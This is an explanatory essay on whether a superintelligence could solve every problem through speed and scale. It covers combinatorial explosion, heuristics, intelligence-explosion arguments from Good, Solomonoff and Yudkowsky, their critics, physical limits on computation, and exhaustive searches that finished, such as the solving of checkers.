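# Could a superintelligence solve every problem through speed and scale?

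## What does it mean to solve a problem by searching?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Some people who take the idea seriously hold that disease, climate change and poverty persist because humanity lacks enough thinking power, so a large and fast enough mind would solve them. In his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. Others answer that such problems contain more possibilities than any machine could work through. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that even a computer using every particle in the universe could not examine all the options that a realistically complex goal opens up, and he rejects the idea of a godlike AI "able to solve any problem".

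Both sides treat solving a problem as a kind of search. The idea comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs in the 1950s. In their account, a problem has a starting state, a set of permitted steps that turn one state into another, and a test for success. Solving it means finding a sequence of steps from the starting state to one that passes the test.

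In solving 3x + 2 = x + 8, the starting state is the equation as written. The permitted steps are the operations that keep both sides equal, such as subtracting the same amount from each. The test is whether the line has the form "x = some number". A person could guess numbers and substitute them one at a time, and would soon reach 3, but people who know algebra don't do this. They subtract x from both sides to remove it from the right, subtract 2 to remove it from the left, and then divide by 2. Each step removes a difference between the current equation and the form they want, and they don't have to explore steps that lead nowhere.

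Equations like this are unusual because there is only one path to follow, whereas chess branches at every move. Heylighen estimates that a player has about 30 possible moves each turn and that a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of play. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Computer scientists call this growth a combinatorial explosion. Every extra step or part multiplies the number of possibilities, though people intuitively expect it to add only a few.

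### Counting the routes

The standard example is a salesman who has to visit several towns once each and return home by the shortest route. The possible routes are easy to count. With n towns, including his home, he has n − 1 choices for the first stop, n − 2 for the second, and so on down to one. Multiplying these gives (n − 1)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers up to that point. This counts every loop twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different routes. Four towns have three routes, but the number grows rapidly as towns are added, as this table shows for a machine that measures a billion routes a second.

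| Towns | Routes | Time to measure them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 15 | about 4 × 10¹⁰ | 44 seconds |
| 20 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | about two years |
| 25 | about 3 × 10²³ | about ten million years |
| 60 | about 7 × 10⁷⁹ | about 2 × 10⁶³ years |

The search space is the set of all candidate solutions, or sequences of steps, that a problem allows. Exhaustive search, or brute force, examines every candidate in that space or proves that any it skips cannot affect the answer.

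Speeding up this machine lets it handle only slightly larger problems. If it were a million times faster, it could check every route through 24 towns in the two years it used to need for 20. Even if a billion of these faster machines divided the routes among them, 60 towns would still take about 2 × 10⁴⁸ years.

A salesman with 60 towns on his list can still find a tour by always driving to the nearest town he has not yet visited. He has to check 59 distances for the first leg, 58 for the second, and 1,770 altogether, which a patient person could do with a map in an afternoon. The tour will usually be fairly short but not the shortest, because this rule tends to leave a few out-of-the-way towns for the end. A rule like this, which directs the search to promising candidates without guaranteeing the best one, is called a heuristic.

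He can then improve the tour by reversing some stretch of it, keeping the change if the total distance falls, and trying again until no such change helps. This is hill-climbing, which Heylighen describes as about the only heuristic that applies to problems in general. Most others depend on knowledge of a particular field. But hill-climbing can stop at a tour that no small change improves, even though a quite different tour is shorter. It also needs a score for every intermediate attempt, so that the solver can tell whether the last change helped. Distance provides that score here, but many problems have no comparable score until the work is finished.

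The enormous numbers in the table rule out checking every route, but they do not show that the problem is unsolvable. Specialised programs have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of towns without listing the routes. Heylighen's claim about the computer the size of the universe also applies only to examining every option systematically, and he says himself that heuristics exist to avoid having to do that. We cannot tell by counting possibilities whether heuristics are good enough for the problems people care about.

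A verifier is a procedure that reliably and quickly checks whether a candidate solves the problem. If the salesman wants a tour under 1,000 kilometres, he can check any proposed route by adding up 60 distances. If he wants the shortest tour of all, he can't learn from that sum whether a shorter one exists, and nobody knows a way to check that is fast in every case. The towns and roads are the same in both versions, so a small change in the question can leave a problem without a known verifier.

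### Searching less

Newell and Simon concluded from this that intelligence, for a solver with limited resources, lies in choosing well what to try next, so that good candidates come up early, rather than in the amount of search. Their evidence included chess programs of the 1970s, which examined as many as a million branches in choosing a move. Grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred and played much better. They had stored about 50,000 patterns, by the estimate of the time, and recognised which moves deserved attention.

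A solver can search cleverly only if there is a pattern to recognise. Newell and Simon asked what would happen if the solutions were scattered through the search space at random. No solver could then be cleverer than any other, though one might be luckier, and one that tried more candidates per second would finish sooner on average. A combination lock is close to this case. When the space does have structure, a solver that detects it can skip most of the candidates, and sometimes nearly all of them.

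Newell and Simon's best illustration is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover it exactly. A machine could try every arrangement. A person might instead notice that opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the person can tell, without placing any dominoes, that an exact covering is impossible. Newell and Simon added the fair qualification that some search may remain, because the solver still has to find the idea of counting colours by looking through possible ways of describing the problem. They thought this second kind of search was largely unexplored.

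### Faster, more numerous or better

The difference between trying more options and choosing better ones matters for what "superintelligence" could mean. Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills among those fields, and left open what such an intellect would be made of. Recent definitions are often more demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report allows that such a system might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

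In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. His example is a simulated brain on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints the passage, in which a brain running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would not speed up, so to the mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a teacup falling from a friend's hand would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

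A collective superintelligence combines a large number of smaller intellects so that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. Adding members or organising them better improves it. It does best on work that divides into parts. Measuring routes divides perfectly, since each machine can take its own share and report the shortest route it found. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that divides badly: a person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten people looking at once would be only a little faster than one. Members of a group also have to spend time sharing information.

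The last form is quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, follows Bostrom in defining it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee given a million years would presumably not arrive at algebra. In terms of search, a quality superintelligence would notice the colours on the board while other solvers were still laying dominoes, and it would have such insights on problems where no human ever would.

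People usually express this hope as "speed and scale", which covers the first two forms. More computing power allows either longer chains of reasoning in the same time or more reasoning in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues list both among the advantages that machines gain over brains as hardware improves. Better judgement about what to try is a separate requirement, though scale can help with it too. Developers have made AI systems more capable by using more computation to train them, and in that sense scale has already improved quality to some extent. Genewein and colleagues leave open how long this will continue and at what rate, and they state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

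Bostrom has a more general reason for thinking that the boundary matters little in the end. The forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, because some tasks suit a fast mind and others suit a crowd. But a fast mind could spend its time designing a better one, a well-organised crowd could do the same, and a better mind could invent faster hardware or assemble a crowd. Since each form could eventually build the others, they can all do the same things indirectly.

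This is plausible as a claim about what is possible in the long run, but it assumes that fast or numerous solvers can design a better mind. Somebody has to produce candidate designs and find out which are better, and a test of "better in practically every field" is hard to write. The claim also covers only what happens "eventually", whereas a hope about curing a disease soon is about direct reach.

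### What a search needs before it can start

Whatever its size, the salesman's problem is clearly defined by a list of towns, a table of distances and an agreed meaning for "best". A search cannot start without a definition like this, and many of the problems on the optimists' list do not have one. People who want to end poverty disagree about what counts as poverty and what they would give up to reduce it. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems of this type wicked. Even when people agree on a goal, somebody has to decide which facts bear on it. The salesman's map leaves out the weather, the price of petrol and the health of his customers, and he did not have to examine each of those before leaving it out. The frame problem is the question of how a mind can tell what is relevant without first examining everything that might be, and it gets harder as problems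 become more open-ended.

A search also needs a way to generate candidates. This is easy for routes, because every ordering of the towns is a candidate. In chess, a program can easily list the legal moves, but no known procedure lists the winning ones, so players and programs generate legal moves and estimate which are good. The generator also limits what a search can find. If it produces only orderings of 60 towns, the search will never produce a plan that skips a town and has someone telephone the customer there instead.

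Finally, there has to be a way to test each candidate. A computer can quickly check a fully formal mathematical proof. Chemists can list millions of candidate drugs, but learning whether one works and is safe means giving it to patients and waiting, and a faster machine for proposing drugs does not shorten that wait. A country that adopts an economic policy cannot rerun the same decade without it. A solver that is a million times faster is most useful when the problem is clear and candidates are easy to produce and check. Better heuristics might make up for a poor way of generating candidates, but a slow test would still take time, and if the problem has not been clearly stated, people would still have to agree on what they want.

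## Why do some people expect a superintelligence to solve almost everything?

Most versions of this hope go back to an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition, as organism.earth's page of Good's sayings does.

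Good's conclusion is about inventions, and ending a famine or a war takes more than inventions. Roanoke College quotes him second-hand as saying that such machines could even make useful political and economic suggestions, a modest claim by later standards. But he thought the matter urgent, and he began his paper's abstract by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

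### The speed explosion

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, tried to put dates on the explosion. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that machines had become as capable as human computer scientists and that people kept buying more of them. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, including the machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

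dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation means that spending (R) adds researchers, and adds more of them when computing is cheap. The second means that a bigger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double the power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

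Because c is squared, a large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast. Unlike ordinary exponential growth, this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. If people spend a tenth of the starting price of a whole artificial community each year, that date comes after 11 years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth of the starting price only about doubles the wait, to 21 and a half years.

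Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that such a result usually means the equations have broken down, and that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. For undiscovered technologies, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He considered a more modest case, a scientific community 100 times as large as the existing one. He asked readers to imagine receiving in a single year everything the previous hundred years had produced, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission, lasers and computers. He meant this partly as a warning, noting that people had used nuclear energy badly despite having had decades to think about it.

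Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity" for the point at which such a runaway begins. In his 1993 essay, he observed that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out actions in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open up a similar gap between themselves and us. The comparison helps the optimists, because the human jump happened. But it is evidence for the power of better thinking at least as much as faster thinking, since people overtook evolution by skipping most of its trials rather than by running them faster.

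The most extreme version came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 17 when he published *Staring into the Singularity*. Announcing the essay on a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) summed up the meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Its opening lines, which Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog, assume that computing speed doubles every two years. They argue that if computers do the research, speed should double every two years of the computers' own time, so each doubling would come sooner than the last.

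*Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a mailing-list post from the same month, apparently also by Yudkowsky, works this out with a doubling time of eighteen months. After the first doubling, the researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine calendar months and the one after that takes four and a half. The total never exceeds three years, however many doublings follow, so the post predicts that computing power will reach infinity three years after computers match human researchers, in about 2025.

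The same post then calls these arguments "totally implausible". When the economist Robin Hanson quoted the essay two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the passage only illustrated positive feedback. He wrote that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, and that the scenario left out increases in intelligence as opposed to speed. On his website, Yudkowsky now describes everything he wrote up to 2002 as "completely obsolete" and says that the Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, the trend of ever cheaper computing.

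In *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky also argued that no problem is hard in itself, only hard for minds at a certain level, and that a large enough improvement in the quality of intelligence would make every problem obvious. This strongest form of the hope generalises from cases in which a cleverer person saw what others had missed. It goes too far, because mathematicians have known since the 1930s of problems that no procedure can solve in general.

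### From forecasts to promises

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience. He argued that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at today's rate would take only 25 years. (Steady doubling every decade would actually make it about 30.) The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, summarises Kurzweil's 2005 book as predicting that by around 2045 technology will let people transcend biology and live forever. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a critical chapter in the essay collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026), quotes a passage that also predicts the end of pollution, hunger and poverty.

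Heads of AI companies now make promises of this kind. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), expected fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics to become commonplace, though he wrote that this would happen incrementally. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he considered what would follow if AI could do a decade of research in a year or a month. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more guarded. His *Machines of Loving Grace* includes progress on poverty and peace among his hopes but distinguishes his predictions from "sci-fi" visions of the Singularity. By February 2026 such hopes were so familiar that an article in *Global Policy Journal* listed disease, climate, longevity, food, water, poverty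 and space travel in one sentence before turning to the risks.

### The argument and its arithmetic

None of these authors sets out the whole argument formally, but it needs something like the following steps.

1. Disease, poverty and climate change persist mainly because people have not thought of good enough solutions.
2. Machine thought can become far faster and more plentiful, and no limit to this is near.
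3. More and faster thought turns into results in the world without long delays.
4. Therefore enough machine thought will make these problems fall.

Some people believe that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back, a view the writer Kevin Kelly calls "thinkism". If they are right, a superintelligence could greatly speed up progress by supplying far more thinking. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in under nine hours and a century of it in about five weeks. It would get through the roughly 80,000 working hours of a 40-year career in 80 hours.

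A million copies of an AI running at ordinary human speed wouldn't sleep or take holidays, so each would work about 8,800 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person. Together they would do 4.4 million person-years of work each year. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so the copies would increase the world's research work by about half. If each copy also ran 1,000 times faster, they would do roughly 500 times the work of all those researchers.

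How useful the copies are depends on whether the work divides into parts, as the last section explained. Solomonoff thought he had underestimated them, because human scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, whereas the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to all of each other's information. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. But a million copies of one physicist would be less varied than a million different physicists, and would tend to overlook the same things. The fast mind has a different difficulty, which is that it would experience the wait for a one-week experiment as 19 years.

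### Reasons to take it seriously

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) use two trends to estimate how fast the supply of machine thought might grow. The computing needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply the number of AI systems that companies can run by about 25 each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI research effort ever equalled the human total and the trends held, it would be about 25 times as large after one year and 625 times as large after two.

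They don't expect the trends to last indefinitely. They estimate that training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop the growth, and that improvement will be slower over the coming decade than it has been. Even if the pace of discovery rose only with the square root of research effort, a 625-fold increase in effort would still speed it up 25 times. Their measure of effort is a weaker point, because it counts AI research in remote human researchers, people who can think, write and program but cannot do physical experiments. A large number of such researchers would help some sciences much more than others.

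People who argue that more computing power produces better thinking usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a field into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods running on much more computing power overtook them. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem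 to scale without limit.

This is strong evidence, and it partly overturns the lesson that Newell and Simon drew from the chess programs of the 1970s. But in all of Sutton's examples a computer can easily tell success from failure, because a game has a winner and a person can label a recording or a photograph with the right answer. Sutton showed which methods work best as computing grows, but he did not try to show that they can solve every problem.

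Many problems in history also persisted because people didn't know how to solve them. Scurvy killed sailors for centuries, although oranges and lemons would have saved them. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave the fruit to two of twelve sick sailors, and those two recovered quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse list penicillin, synthetic fertilisers and high-yield crops among the products of the last hundred years. These did more against disease and hunger than any amount of good will could have done without them. A mind that found such things sooner would save many lives.

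Even so, the Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795, almost half a century after Lind's trial. Also, a list of solved problems will mostly contain ones that knowledge can solve, so it is weak evidence of how many unsolved problems knowledge can solve.

### Everything at once, or a century in a decade

The promises differ in how much a superintelligence would solve and how soon. The young Yudkowsky came closest to the strong version, in which it solves practically everything almost at once. Vinge also thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye", but he described it as an upheaval and did not promise that it would go well. Kurzweil and Altman promise almost as much as Yudkowsky did, but over years or decades.

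The moderate version of this expectation is that AI will produce about a century's worth of progress in about a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this for technology in general, and Amodei expects something similar for biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse think mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation, while drug development and particle physics would still depend on slow or expensive experiments.

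They also reject the idea that people need only make AI safe and can then use it to solve everything else. To show why, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929. The Hiroshima bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and in the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If technology alone speeds up, it is like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On this view, a superintelligence would bring new weapons and new ways to seize power as well as cures, and people would have to settle some matters, such as how to share power, before it arrived. A participant in a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's ideas had made the related point that problem-solving might grow in proportion to total brainpower, but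 new ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them.

### Does anyone rely on exhaustive search?

None of these authors proposes to solve problems by examining every possibility. Good relied on machines designing better machines. Solomonoff's timetable first required a general theory of problem solving that covered learning and inventing new concepts. In his early essay *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky called smarter beings "smarter generalizers" and gave this as the reason people tire of puzzles that could occupy apes for years. The nearest thing to exhaustive search is Solomonoff's earlier mathematical theory of prediction, which weighs every program that could have produced the data. No computer can compute this in full, and researchers treat it as an ideal to approximate.

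Optimists about superintelligence would gain very little by relying on exhaustive search. A million copies, each running 1,000 times faster, could make a billion times as many attempts, but this would only raise the number of towns they could handle in the travelling salesman problem from 20 to 26. Heylighen's example of a computer made of every particle in the universe therefore refutes a position that few people, if any, hold.

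The speed arguments have a different weakness, because they treat all thinking as equally productive. In Solomonoff's equations, a researcher contributes as much to the twentieth doubling of computing power as to the first, however hard the twentieth turns out to be. Yudkowsky later made the productivity of thinking the central question of his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In its summary, he asks what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its work in larger brains, faster brains or better designs, and says that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's argument formally.

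The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the returns are high enough. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argued that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a single slow step can slow the whole process of improvement. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance. These points mainly weaken the case for self-improvement that keeps accelerating for a long time. The moderate version requires only a large increase in research effort, which might come from building more computers.

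### Accepting risks now

If a superintelligence would solve every other problem, it seems to follow that people should build one first. Good's remark about survival and Yudkowsky's slogan already suggested this. *Writing feedback requested*, a student essay on the forum LessWrong, applied this reasoning to charity, arguing that the philosopher Thomas Pogge and other campaigners against poverty should work towards a good Singularity instead.

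AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, and much of it still comes from fossil fuels. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in October 2024 that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Even if he is right about AI, expecting to miss the goals is a weak reason to accept more emissions, because every further tonne of carbon dioxide adds some warming, and missing by more does more harm.

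The draft of *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* that circulated before peer review accepts that a mind with the greatest possible ability of every kind might solve any problem that has a solution. But it argues that nobody knows how to build such a mind, which might need so much time and computing that its answer on climate came too late. A useful system would have to be more limited, ignoring most of the available information and working to human deadlines. Its developers would have to leave out some abilities without knowing which ones the solution required. The draft also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale. Bats and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their different lives, and a machine that uses language fluently need not be scientifically creative or socially skilled.

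The author also argues that problems like poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require a huge number of people to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, arrive in time, be affordable and be morally acceptable to everyone, and such a solution may not exist. The author concludes that people should not accept a known harm for such a doubtful reward.

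Parts of this reply are weak. Its evidence that machines lack important abilities comes largely from work published between 2019 and 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Requiring that everyone accept a solution is too strict, since governments pass climate laws without unanimous consent. The author also suggests that trying to build a superintelligence could itself lead to extinction through climate change, but doesn't estimate how much warming the extra data centres would cause, so it is hard to say how much Schmidt would be risking.

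The point about coordination is much stronger, and Schmidt's own remarks support it. He expected the world to miss its climate goals because it was not organised to meet them. If he is right, a lack of thinking is not the main reason the climate problem has persisted, and a machine that does more thinking may not provide what is missing.

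## Which problems can be searched exhaustively, and which cannot?

Exhaustive search has answered some questions that experts had given up on. Mathematicians and programmers use it, though few optimists about superintelligence propose it. How far it can go depends mostly on how quickly the search space grows, and much less on how fast the machine is.

### What a faster machine gains

Suppose a solver has b options at every step and a solution takes d steps. Each first step allows b second steps, each of those allows b third steps, and so on, which makes bᵈ sequences altogether. A machine that can examine N sequences in the time available can cover every sequence up to the depth at which bᵈ = N. Taking logarithms gives

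d = log N / log b.

A machine k times faster examines kN sequences in the same time, so its depth is

log(kN) / log b = d + log k / log b.

Speeding up a computer by a given factor adds a fixed number of steps to the depth it can search. With 30 options at each step, as in chess, a machine that is a million times faster can search about four steps deeper, because 30⁴ is roughly a million. Another millionfold speed-up adds four more. If computers double in speed every two years, this search gets one step deeper about every ten years. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used this as one of his arguments against runaway progress in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), writing that exponential improvements "are no match for computational complexity".

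Cutting the number of options helps far more than adding speed. A machine that checks a billion sequences a second can search about 11 steps ahead in a year if it has 30 options at each step. If it could safely discard all but three options at each step, it could search 34 steps ahead in the same time. To search that far with all 30 options, it would have to run about 10³⁴ times faster.

Game-playing programs can safely discard some options. Suppose a program has already found a move that guarantees a draw. If it then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to a second move, it can drop that move without examining the other replies. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) explains that in the best case this method, called alpha-beta search, examines only about the square root of bᵈ positions. The program can then look twice as far ahead, and a millionfold speed-up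 gains it eight steps instead of four.

For many problems, the work grows much more slowly than this. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² operations, so a computer that is a million times faster can multiply numbers 1,000 times as long in the same time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. He admits that the rule can mislead, since a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but such cases have turned out to be rare.

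### The physical ceiling

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no machine or organism can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. He reasoned that a computer has to represent information physically, and that a mass m contains at most the energy mc², where c is the speed of light. Quantum mechanics prevents a measurement lasting a time t from separating energies that are closer than about h/t, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the total energy by this smallest difference gives at most mc²t/h distinguishable units, each of which can carry one bit.

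His argument was rough, as he said, but a later calculation produced a similar result. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer.

Bremermann then imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed. It could have processed about 10⁹³ bits. Problems that need more than this are sometimes called transcomputational, a term that *Transcomputational Problems* explains. Even if examining a sequence of steps required processing just one bit, this computer could search only 63 steps deep with 30 options at each step.

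That is slightly more than Heylighen's estimate for chess requires. His 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences outnumber the particles in the universe, and he calls examining them "absolutely uncomputable". But counting particles is a poor way to decide what is computable, because one particle can process many bits. Writing down 60 moves with 30 options each takes about 294 bits, so listing every sequence would take about 10⁹¹ bits, which is just within Bremermann's limit. The estimate Bremermann quoted for chess, 10¹²⁰ sequences, is far beyond it. Nobody will build a machine to list either set of sequences.

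Bremermann concluded that "sheer speed of data processing" would not solve the difficulties researchers then had with pattern recognition and theorem proving. He pointed out that a grid of 100 by 100 black or white cells has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Computers have since learned to recognise pictures without searching through the possible patterns, but the learning required vastly faster computers. He was right that exhaustive search would fail, but speed mattered more than he expected.

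Bremermann also knew that evolution had faced similarly large numbers of combinations. Ten thousand genes with only two versions each allow about 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and natural selection produced working organisms after trying a tiny fraction of them. He and his programmer, S. Salaff, tried to imitate this by having a computer combine partial solutions, as sexual reproduction combines genes. The method solved small optimisation problems with up to four variables in a few seconds. With eight variables, the whole population of candidate solutions drifted to one side of the search space and got stuck.

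The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby applied Bremermann's limit to the study and control of complicated systems. In a 1965 journal entry, listed in ashby.info's *Bremermann's limit*, he called it "physically impossible" to select one option from more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁷. This number is far larger than 10⁹³ because Ashby was counting bits, and each bit can halve the options that remain. Someone who could always ask a question that ruled out half of Heylighen's chess sequences would need only about 294 questions to settle on one, while an exhaustive search would have to look at all 4 × 10⁸⁸. Most useful problem-solving methods fall between these extremes.

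In 1966 Ashby noted that nobody could study an arbitrary relation in which more than about 270 variables had to be considered together. If each variable is either on or off, 270 of them have about 10⁸¹ combinations. This limit applies to arbitrary relations. Engineers can study an electricity grid with many thousands of parts because most parts affect only a few others directly. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (2019) reviews how later cyberneticists used the limit, and rejects the idea that learning and designing must involve astronomical amounts of computation.

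### Two early critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus cited the growth of possibilities as an argument against artificial intelligence in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He noticed that researchers kept succeeding early on with simple problems and then failing on larger ones. In his view, chess programs could only check alternatives one by one, whereas a good player first picks out the interesting part of the board and checks moves there. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could program this ability as one more rule, because it depended on a sense of the whole situation.

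In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill similarly blamed the combinatorial explosion for the disappointing results of general-purpose programs. He thought the programs that did perform well succeeded because people had put a great deal of knowledge about one narrow field into them. British funding for AI research fell sharply afterwards.

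Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus were right that a program that solved toy problems by searching couldn't solve real ones just by searching more. But they underestimated how much a program could gain by looking a few moves further ahead. Dreyfus himself lost a game to a chess program, Mac Hack, in 1967. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes, that is enough to search about seven moves ahead with 30 options at each move, or at best 14 with alpha-beta search. This fell far short of the end of the game, but with a good way of scoring positions it was enough to win.

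### Three searches that finished

Exhaustive search goes further than winning, because it has to prove that no better answer exists. This table shows three successes.

| Problem | Search space | What the computers examined | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ positions | roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ positions | dozens of computers, for most of 1989 to 2007 |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | about 4 × 10²³⁵⁵ ways of dividing the numbers | a million cases, split into billions of smaller ones | 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processors |
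| Fifth Busy Beaver value | 16.7 trillion machines | 181,385,789 machines | 45 minutes on 13 processors |

In checkers (draughts), Schaeffer and colleagues proved that neither side can force a win. They worked from both ends of the game. One program started with a single piece on the board and computed the result of every position with up to ten pieces, 39 trillion in all. Another searched forward from the opening until it reached those positions, which happened fairly soon because the rules force players to capture. Removing duplicate positions and using alpha-beta search left only 19 of about 300 three-move openings to solve. Proving that a player can always draw requires only one good answer to each move the opponent might make, so they could skip most of the tree. They examined about one position in three and a half million.

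Faster hardware greatly sped up the work on checkers. Schaeffer's team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the results for positions with up to eight pieces, but only a month to repeat the work in 2001. In *Solving checkers a great idea* (2007), Schaeffer concluded that "really big problems are not so big". But chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, about the square of the number for checkers, and his team expected it to stay unsolved for a long time.

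A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Pythagorean triples problem is whether the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards.

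Their program could rule out many divisions at once, because each choice forces others. If 3 and 4 are in one group, 5 has to go in the other, which may force further numbers. As soon as some number fits in neither group, the program can reject every division that begins with those choices. For example, 7,825 forms one triple with 5,180 and 5,865 and another with 625 and 7,800. In every valid division up to 7,824, the first pair is together in one group and the second pair is together in the other, so 7,825 fits in neither.

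The choice of which numbers to assign first greatly affected how long the search took. Heule and colleagues estimated that it would take 300,000 processor-hours with the program's standard rule for this choice, and adjusting the rule by hand cut that to 35,000. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and the team described such proofs, from a human point of view, as "a giant heap of random information". A computer can still check the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a later formal check, which took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases covered the whole space and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each one failed.

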